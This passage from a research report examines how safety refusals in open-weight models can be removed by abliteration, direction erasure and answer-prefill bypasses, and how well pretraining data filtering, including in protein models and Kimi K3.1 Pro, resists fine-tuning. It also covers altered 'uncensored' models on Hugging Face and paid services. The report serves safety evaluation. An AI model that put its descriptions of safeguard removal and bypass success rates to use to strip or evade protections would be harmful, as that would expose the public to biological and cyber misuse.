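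The main results combine all subjects in one score, so they do not show whether biology refusals were harder to remove than cyber refusals. The test software can also score biology, chemistry and cyber separately, using requests from FAR.AI. The researchers found that these scores tended to rise with the main one, but the correlation is too loose to rule out differences between subjects.

### Older and newer models

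Better safety training might make refusals harder to remove even without special hardening. The creator of one removal method reports that standard abliteration often fails on the latest models. Young tested this in the November 2026 comparison of older and newer releases, using two pairs of models from Qwen and one pair each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. The models in four pairs had 22 billion to 32 billion weights, and those in the second Qwen pair were smaller.

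Young edited every model with at least three methods that erase refusal directions, and with a broader method that does not assume refusal lies along any direction. Young gave each method the same number of attempts and the same limit on how far it could change the model's responses to harmless requests. Almost none of the 972 harmful test requests had been used in the editing. Four public test sets supplied 772 of the requests, and the other 200 came from a collection of malicious-code requests that Young had compiled.

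The table shows how many percentage points higher the newer model's refusal rate was than the older model's after editing. A positive figure means refusals had become harder to remove.

| Pair | Erasing directions, all requests | Public test sets | Malicious code | Broader method, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +10.7 | +11.0 | +9.4 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +4.7 | −6.8 | +49.3 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +36.9 | +45.2 | +4.8 | −2.5 |
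| Mistral | −1.2 | −1.6 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen | +17.3 | +20.2 | +5.9 | +14.2 |

Removal had not become uniformly harder. The malicious-code requests made up only about a fifth of the total, but in the Gemma pair the difference on them was large enough to reverse the sign of the average:

(772 × (−6.8) + 200 × 49.3) / 972 = 4.7

Some of this difference existed before any editing. The unaltered newer Gemma refused malicious-code requests 27 points more often than its predecessor, and public ones 5.7 points less often. One of the three direction-erasing methods failed completely on the newer model, and excluding it changes the overall increase of 4.7 points to a decrease of 1.1.

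The newer Gemma's refusals of malicious code were not durable either, since the model refused only 0.6% of all 972 requests (about six) after the broader method. Cyber refusals can therefore outlast others under one kind of removal and almost disappear under another. The OLMo pair showed the opposite pattern, with a large increase on the public sets and very little on malicious code. Neither pair supports a general rule about which category is more durable. Young did not report biology separately.

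Chance also affects these comparisons. When Young repeated the editing of the small Qwen pair with a different random starting point, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point increase under the broader method disappeared. Only the OLMo increase was clearly larger than this variation by both of Young's estimates. One possible explanation is that OLMo's newer training used more varied refusals, which Labunets found can make removing a single direction less effective, but Young did not test this.

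Even OLMo's resistance held only against the methods and effort used in the experiment. After Young's most successful edit, the newer OLMo model still refused 10.8% of requests, while a version someone else had already published refused only 0.7%.

### How the judge changes the result

Kuo and colleagues tested TAR on set A twice. Abliteration succeeded on 26% of requests in one test and 83% in the other. The tests used different AI judges and different requests from the same collection, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the judge.

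Hossain and colleagues isolated the effect by giving the same responses to two automated judges, one of which had been trained to reproduce the other's scores. After malicious attacks, the first judge's scores averaged 0.85 for both one of the hardened Llama models and the undefended model. The second judge's scores averaged 0.70 for the hardened model and 0.76 for the undefended one, so the defence appears slightly helpful only by the second judge's scores.

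The scoring method can also hide what a model still knows. Qi and colleagues first tested TAR's original biology version by checking which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, and the model did no better than guessing. When they presented the questions as a conversation and had GPT-4o or a person grade the full replies, it scored above 45%. The developers' second version no longer had this weakness.

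To compare judges, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *p* is the share of responses on which two judges agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each judge labels 80% of responses as refusals, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance, so agreement on 90% gives a kappa of only about 0.69.

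In earlier work that Young cites, agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.37 for counting stock phrases, 0.61 for WildGuard (Young's main judge), and about 0.81 for AI judges trained specifically for the task. In Young's own data, the kappa between phrase counting and WildGuard was 0.73 for the unedited models but about 0.4 for the edited ones.

Phrase counting results also depend on how much of each response is checked. Young's finding that phrase counting had no consistent bias applied only to the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of each response. Over the full response, phrase counting gave the edited models a refusal rate 8.4 percentage points higher than WildGuard did, mainly because many long answers included warnings or disclaimers later on. The gap was wider for eight altered models that other people had published, whose refusal rate was 22.9% by phrase counting and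 6.4% by WildGuard.

Young did not check any of the responses by hand, so it is unclear which measure is right when the two disagree. Young recommends having people label about 100 disputed responses for each pair of models, which would measure the error rate to within about 6 points if the true rate were near 10%. A comparison of cyber and biology would need a similar check in each category, since a judge could be more accurate on one subject than the other.

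## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Data filtering keeps a model from learning dangerous material, whereas hardened refusals protect knowledge the model still has. Removing every refusal from a filtered model leaves one that complies with requests for help with a biological weapon but lacks the knowledge to provide it. FAR.AI's metric multiplies accuracy by compliance. Removing refusals pushes compliance towards 1, but filtering keeps accuracy near the level of guessing.

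In small language models, filtering biology out of the training data has withstood far more retraining than hardened refusals have. Someone with the right data can still undo the filtering easily, and it fails when the model can look the information up. Most of the evidence on hacking comes from one company, which removed hacking material late in training and found that its model kept most of its hacking ability.

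### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

The most thorough test on language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The researchers trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in which documents the researchers left out.

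Running an AI model on that much text would take a lot of computation, so the researchers filtered in two stages. A simple program searched every document for terms common in writing about biological threats, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples, then selected which of the rest to remove. This classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

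The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged. This removed 8.4% of the main collection and 9.4% of a smaller, more specialised collection used at the end of training. A milder version used the classifier to keep harmless documents in the smaller collection, so only 5% of it was removed. Both versions tended to remove too much rather than too little. A lot of ordinary medical writing mentions pathogens, so the strict filter must also have removed a lot of harmless biology.

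To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. They noticed that always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that, instead of listing the options together, measured the probability the model assigned to each one.

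The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering lowered scores on the multiple-choice version by less than circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when the input involves a dangerous subject. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' abilities outside biology.

### Resistance to retraining

The researchers never trained these models to act as assistants, so there was no refusal behavior to remove. The models' low scores therefore reflect missing knowledge rather than refusals.

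The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on scientific text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the filtered-out knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model is therefore unlikely to give it dangerous knowledge of biology by accident, even if the fine-tuning damages the model's refusals.

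O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about biological threats. This did not help much, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

A less thorough filter leaves more dangerous knowledge in the model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. Accuracy above chance on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, while useful abilities remained. With a drop of that size, a hypothetical model that scored 55% on four-option questions would still score about 45%, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

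### When the information comes from outside

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. When given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model performed well.

Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so combining it with filtering addressed this weakness. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

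O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a paper can also read it, so a model that merely repeats what it finds may add little danger. This argument is strongest for someone who already understands the paper. A novice might need a model to explain it, connect it with other papers or work out why an experiment failed, and a short question about an abstract does not test whether a model can do these things. In OpenAI's worst-case test, gpt-oss got better at biology partly by learning to search the web. Scores measured without web access will therefore overstate how well filtering works for a model that has it, especially where the missing information is easy to find.

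### The protein-model study

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of filtering in a more specialised kind of model, the protein language model. A protein is a chain of amino acids and can be written as a string of letters. The model learns by guessing hidden letters in millions of these strings. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually release the weights.

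In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, they compared a model trained on the full protein collection with models trained without certain viral proteins. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the collection. The mildest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

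Filtering viral proteins out of the training data reduced how much the models improved with size on viral proteins, but barely affected their improvement on other proteins. The researchers compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relationship. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and 0.071 with it, about a third as much. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

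The effect of filtering on viral proteins varied widely between families of viruses. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.124 on average, but by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. A developer who reported only the average would make the safeguard seem much more even than it is.

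The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their training data, and measured how much computation each needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results for guessing hidden letters in viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations. Maiwald and colleagues give a dollar cost for the largest model, and the other costs are based on the same price per calculation.

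| Weights in the model | Computation to undo the filter (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

These figures are for proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, the group that took the most compute to recover. Restoring performance on the viruses that the researchers class as pathogens of concern took less, 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs in the 650-million-weight model.

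Fine-tuning on data that the filter allowed could restore some of the lost ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it remained ahead.

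AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". It also notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason for releasing weights openly. Evo 2, a model that works with whole genomes, relies on this method. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from the training data.

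Two groups have questioned how much protection filtering gives. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) examines biological models for signs of the missing knowledge. Scale AI, which took part in the study, reports that such knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded, which improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to prevent. But no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the lost ability came back. Maiwald and colleagues trained matched pairs of models to make such a comparison possible.

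### Why the two studies seem to disagree

O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard yet tested, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. They disagree mostly because they applied different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards, nearly all of which fail much sooner. Maiwald and colleagues asked whether the cost of undoing the filtering would stop anyone.

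A rough calculation puts the two results on the same scale. Training a language model takes about six calculations for each weight and each token. For 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens, this gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹

or about 12.6 exaFLOPs. That is slightly less than the 14 to 24 exaFLOPs needed for the largest protein model. By this measure, the filter in the language models was no harder to undo, although those models had more than twice as many weights.

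Maiwald and colleagues take the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* as the most that recovery would require, and estimate that such a run would take about ten hours on a high-end chip and cost about $50. That is far more than the few hundred steps that undo other safeguards, but a hobbyist could afford it.

The two situations do differ in how easily an attacker could find the training data. Public databases hold most of the relevant viral proteins in the format a protein model reads. Text about biological weapons is scattered, uneven in quality and sometimes secret. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection that its creators share only with people who register. The $50 estimate doesn't include the work of assembling an equivalent collection. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers would also lack the skill to fine-tune a model.

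This makes controlling the data more promising than the low cost of computation suggests. In the 650-million-weight protein model, leaving particular virus families out of the training data mainly affected predictions about those families, so the model could not readily make up for the missing data with data from other families. If the most dangerous data were hard to obtain, someone with the weights and plenty of computing power would still lack the data they needed. Restricting access would do little about viral sequences already in public databases.

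### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, which also made the Kimi K2 model used in the 24-model experiment, removed data about a different subject in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. It is a version of Kimi K3 trained with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

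According to Maier's summary of the announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this later training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the exercises. Before the release, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

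Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model receives a flawed program, its source code and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's figures.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
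| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5 |

Moonshot removed the training material that most obviously taught software exploitation, but the released K3.1 Pro is still far better at this skill than its predecessor, Kimi K3. It gained 47.7 points over Kimi K3, five-sixths of the 57.2 points it would have gained without the removal.

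Scores this close to the top of a test can make a difference look smaller than it is. The share of tasks the model failed to solve doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Moonshot also gave the two versions of K3.1 Pro three attempts at each task. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the share of tasks solved would be

1 − (1 − *p*)³

A score of 90.5% then implies a 54% chance of success on each attempt, and 81% implies 43%. These figures are only rough estimates because real tasks vary in difficulty, but they suggest the removal had a somewhat larger effect than the headline scores show. Even so, the removal did not make the model poor at hacking.

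According to Maier, Moonshot says that hacking ability came with broad training in programming. This is plausible because, to exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it fails, and keep testing ideas without losing track. Ordinary programming tasks teach all of these skills. General mistakes also caused most of gpt-oss's failures in OpenAI's hacking tests, so a model that stops making them should get better at hacking without training on more text about it.

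But the timing of the removal could also explain the result. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their text from the start of pretraining, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3 and removed security material only from the later stages. K3.1 Pro presumably kept what Kimi K3 had learned about security during pretraining, and the later training may have taught it to use that knowledge better. Moonshot's filter may also have missed relevant material. Because the comparison covers only late removal in one model, it can't show what would have happened if the model had never read about software flaws.

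Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the comparison either, because the company has published neither the test nor the version trained without the removal. If the test had only 50 tasks, for example, a gap of 9.5 points could easily be due to chance.

Outside evidence supports the view that Kimi K3 started with little hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that missing training data may explain the gap. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. If that is true, Kimi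 K3 would have learned a lot about programming from those answers but very little about hacking.

That would mean leaving out cyber data can hold back a model's hacking ability, at least for a while. The jump from 33.3% to 81% suggests that the effect does not last once a developer adds enough general training. However, this is a hypothesis, because it relies on an unconfirmed accusation about what Kimi K3 learned from.

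### Whether biology can be filtered more cleanly than cyber

Biology should be easier to filter than hacking because much of what makes a model dangerous in biology is specific facts, such as how a particular virus behaves. A developer can remove the documents that contain those facts and still sell a good general assistant. Hacking skill is harder to separate from ordinary programming. The experiments fit this view. After biology filtering, small language models scored no better than chance on one test, with no visible loss of ability outside biology. Moonshot's model kept most of its cyber ability after cyber material was removed.

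These experiments can't be compared fairly because they differ in model size, in the stage of training at which the developers removed the data, and in what they measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested only whether a model could recall facts about biological threats, while Moonshot tested only whether a model could complete a practical task. A model with cyber data filtered out might do badly on factual questions about old software flaws and still exploit new ones, and one with biology data filtered out might fail the factual questions and still be useful to someone planning an experiment.

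Filtering biology also makes a model less useful for medicine and public health, which rely on much of the same knowledge as biological weapons do. The general scores showed no harm from filtering, but they measure abilities outside biology, so they are little guide to what a doctor or a vaccine researcher would lose.

A fair test would train three copies of one model from scratch, one without material on biological threats, one without material on hacking, and one with nothing removed. The experimenters would then give all three copies practical tasks in both fields, test their ordinary biology and programming, and measure how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge. If the copy trained without hacking material lost most of its ability to exploit software but could still program well, hacking would be as easy to filter as biology. The claim that biology is easier to filter would also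 fail if the copy trained without material on biological threats could work out the missing knowledge from general biology. No one seems to have published such a test as of early December 2026.

It is also uncertain whether the results for biology hold at the scale of the best models, though some of the evidence is encouraging. Filtering had a larger effect in larger protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found the same trend in language models with up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion weights. The largest protein model had 20 times as many weights as the 150-million-weight one, and undoing the filtering cost roughly 30 to 80 times as much.

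Extending this trend to the largest models involves a lot of guesswork. If cost grew in proportion to size, the $50 for a language model with 6.9 billion weights would become about $7,000 for one with a trillion. It would be higher if cost grew as steeply as in the protein models, and lower for a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small part of its weights at a time. An amount in this range would deter a casual user, but not a government or a well-funded group.

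Small filtering errors also matter more in large training datasets. Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens of text, 1% of it concerns dangerous biology, and the filter misses 0.1% of that portion. The model would train on 150 million tokens about the subject, about half as many as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to undo their filter. A more capable model might also learn more from each document the filter missed, or fill in missing steps by reasoning.

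Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps the data. The developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training, then deletes those weights before publishing the model. The developer can keep the complete version on its own servers for approved users. This could give security companies a model with strong cyber abilities without including those abilities in a public release. But if hacking ability comes mostly from general programming skill, as Moonshot's result suggests, deleting the weights that hold security knowledge would leave much of that ability in the published model.

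## Released models: independent tests and the spread of altered versions

Moonshot left hacking material out of the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the company still relies on refusals to keep the model from sharing the dangerous knowledge it has. Outside tests of models released in 2026 found that, in both biology and cyber, such refusals stop nearly all direct requests for help with an attack but very few of those that use a simple trick. People have also published thousands of altered copies of open-weight models. Hardly anyone has tested these copies one harm category at a time, so it is unclear how many have lost only their cyber refusals.

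### Direct requests and simple bypasses

FAR.AI, which developed the software that measures safety gaps, tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. When the researchers wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, using the same short text every time, compliance rose to as much as 99.4%. The bypass worked in every threat domain they tested.

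This kind of bypass does not change the weights, so the model refuses again as soon as the user stops supplying the opening of its answer. A company that hosts a model can stop its customers from writing part of the answer, but anyone who runs the weights controls all the text that the model reads.

One text may work on every subject because safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. If the answer already has an agreeable opening, the model tends to continue from it, whatever the request is about. But an agreeable opening had much less effect when Kuo and colleagues tried it on a small Llama model.

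FAR.AI had found the same weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, six months earlier. In Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine's *Security Stress Test* (2026), the model refused every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three bypasses succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The bypasses took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare, and the quickest reused text posted on social media for an older DeepSeek model. The bypassed model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers could be useful.

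The bypass succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, so the results don't show whether refusals in some domains would have held up better against a weaker one. To compare biology with cyber, FAR.AI would need a bypass that works only some of the time.

The results still matter for selective removal. Kimi K2 still refused 88% of chemical and biological requests after the edit to its cyber refusals. If those remaining refusals are as easy to get around as the ones in Kimi K3.1 Pro, they would stop someone who asks directly but not someone with a working bypass. No one has published a test of a bypass on the edited Kimi K2.

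### Biology and cyber in Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the model on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, is a better example of how protection can differ between biology and cyber before anyone alters a model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights, but tested only cyber. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attempting offensive operations.

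A lack of skill limited Kimi K3 in these tests. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model a month earlier. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, which the most capable models did on an average of 20 tasks. On the simulated corporate network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The network had no active defenders, so the one success shows only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone gives it initial access.

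In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter on, and through another company that ran the published weights without a filter. Moonshot's service returned an empty answer to 93.1% of the 1,273 harmless biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Without the filter, Kimi K3 answered 88.9% of them correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o (85.0%).

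The model therefore contained the knowledge, and the filter kept people from getting at it. The filter also blocked a great deal outside biology.

| Kimi K3's responses | Through Moonshot, with the filter (%) | Through another host, without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless questions | 70 | 4 |
| Refused unsafe requests | 98 | 86.5 |
| Tried to persuade people towards clearly harmful ends | 0 | 58 |

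The first two rows allow a rough estimate of how selective the filter was. Suppose the model refuses a share *r* of requests on its own and the filter independently blocks a share *f*. The share that goes unanswered is then

*R* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*

so *f* = (*R* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). For unsafe requests this gives (0.98 − 0.865) / 0.135, or about 85%. For harmless questions it gives (0.70 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 69%. By this estimate the filter blocked harmless questions nearly as readily as unsafe requests. The model also wrote out its reasoning in the tests through Moonshot but not in the others, so some of the difference may come from that. It could account for much of the change in the third row.

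Even without the filter, the model's refusals were uneven. It refused most of the unsafe requests in one test but complied with more than half of the clearly harmful persuasion tasks in another. Tampering can make a model's refusals uneven by removing them on one subject and leaving them on others, but a developer can also produce a model with uneven refusals before anyone tampers with it.

Comparing the two Kimi K3 evaluations directly would exaggerate the gap between biology and cyber. The institutes gave the model practical tasks and the tools to do them, while Agarwal's biology figures come from exam questions. Kimi K3, like gpt-oss, may treat a hacking exercise differently from an openly harmful request. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused almost all of FAR.AI's direct requests, including those about cyberattacks.

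Agarwal also shows that a filter can make a model seem to lack knowledge it has. Anthropic's closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4% on the same biology questions, about what guessing would give. But filters had blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, and the model got 65.1% of the remaining 516 right. Someone who saw only the overall score might conclude that Anthropic had filtered biology out of the training data. Anyone who made the same mistake about an open-weight model would badly underestimate what people could get from the downloaded weights.

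The audit is one person's work, and its list of test runs gives different figures for the refusal test with no explanation, so the percentages are best treated as approximate. The audit also included a standard set of harmful requests, with answers scored from 0 (safe) to 1. Kimi K3 scored 0.048 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.032. But Struppek and colleagues got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at least 98% of the time, so a good score on a fixed set of requests is a poor guide to how well a model will resist someone looking for a weakness.

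### GLM-5.3 before and after alteration

Few outside groups have tested a leading open-weight model both with and without its refusals. Anthropic did so with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the unaltered model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

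In a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The model therefore refused nothing in any category tested. The study was about cybersecurity, though, so it is weak evidence about whether the model would still refuse requests about biological weapons.

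GLM-5.3 is also capable. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives Anthropic's figures for building working exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and has an interest in presenting open ones as dangerous, but CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment, published 12 days earlier.

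A model this capable can therefore give real help when it complies. In roughly one attempt in eight, GLM-5.3 without refusals can do what Anthropic considered too dangerous to release freely five months earlier.

### Altered copies on Hugging Face

Most people who want an altered model can download one instead of making it themselves. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or similar. Many were still there that month.

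The site held 3.27 million public model collections by late November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), so the July figure is about 0.2% of that total. The count is also a poor measure of how many different models people have altered, since one altered model may appear many times in different sizes and file formats, or under another uploader's name. It also leaves out altered models that carry no such tag.

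Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. The same uploader kept another altered GLM-5.3 on the site, which users must accept conditions to download, and by November was also advertising an unrestricted Kimi K3.1. Other uploaders also market models for offensive security, and one says that its altered GLM-5.3 has produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

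The rules depend on what a model is designed for, but an altered model seldom has a single purpose. Removing refusals across all topics makes a model more willing to help with a cyberattack, a toxin or a frightening short story. The developer of one widely used removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model "into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but considered it different to distribute altered models to everyone. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, admitted feeling "a bit torn".

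Many of the models whose names mention hacking have probably lost their biology refusals as well as their cyber refusals, though without tests by category this is a guess. Removing only cyber refusals takes more care than removing all refusals, and selective removal often failed in the 24-model experiment. An uploader who wants a model for security work has little reason to make that effort, and could remove all refusals and still put "cyber" in the name.

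Uploaders do sometimes publish refusal rates, but usually as a single figure. The uploader of the altered GLM-5.3 says that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. If biology made up a tenth of the test set, that figure could mean that the model still refuses 7.5% of requests on every subject. It could also mean that it refuses 75% of biology requests and none of the others:

0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.075

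One overall number is not enough to tell the first model, which would be dangerous in every category, from the second, which would be a fairly good example of selective removal.

Biology is also awkward for outsiders to test. OpenAI cancelled Agarwal's access to its models, citing prohibited biological use, after Agarwal sent them biology questions during the audit and asked them to grade other models' answers. Independent testers who depend on closed models to grade answers could lose access the same way, which may help explain why so many published tests cover cybersecurity or mix all subjects.

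Some labels are false. In November, the security firm malspark scanned Hugging Face and found five "uncensored" models that carried malicious software or were rigged to install it. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. The most popular, with 1,488 downloads, had the same name as another uploader's altered model, which suggests that the attacker had repackaged that model. Three of the five had "cyber" in their names, so the attackers seem to have been targeting people looking for hacking models.

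The download figures also show that the number of models is a poor measure of use. One of these five models accounted for 61% of the downloads. Among the thousands of altered models on the site, a few may account for nearly all of the use, and many may never be used. Downloads are a poor measure too, because someone may download a model and never run it, while a single copy on a company's servers can serve thousands of people.

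### Paid access to altered models

Hosting matters more as models grow. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the published version stores most of them in about four bits each, half a byte. The weights alone therefore take up roughly

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of any home computer. A person can download an altered copy of such a model for nothing and still be unable to run it. Someone who rents access to one needs no special hardware or knowledge of how to change weights.

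In September 2026, a startup began selling access to open-weight models with their refusals removed from the weights, starting at $20 a month. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, reports that it offers several such models, including GLM-5.3. In tests, models from the company complied with harmful requests in both biology and cyber, giving instructions for culturing dangerous human pathogens and writing code to steal passwords saved in a browser.

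The company places a separate layer of software around its models, where business customers can log what their staff ask and set rules for removing parts of an answer or passing a request to a person. If the company or a customer uses this layer to block certain subjects, the block is outside the weights, like Moonshot's filter. A tester who saw the service decline a request about biological weapons could easily mistake the block for a refusal that had survived the edit, when the same weights might answer the request without the layer.

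This also suggests how a security company could sell a model that helps only with cyber work. It could remove all the refusals and then filter out everything else. To customers, the model would behave much like a selectively edited one. The difference would matter if someone stole or leaked the weights, because a selectively edited model might still refuse to help with a biological weapon, while the model with all its refusals removed would not refuse.

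Mills also mentions an experiment from May 2026 in which the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI safety group, removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The altered models then answered questions about the lethality of ricin and how to spread chlorine gas, and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The experiment tested the general technique rather than the startup's service, which had not yet launched. These individual examples show that refusals in chemistry, biology and cyber can all fail after one general removal, but they provide no rates to compare.

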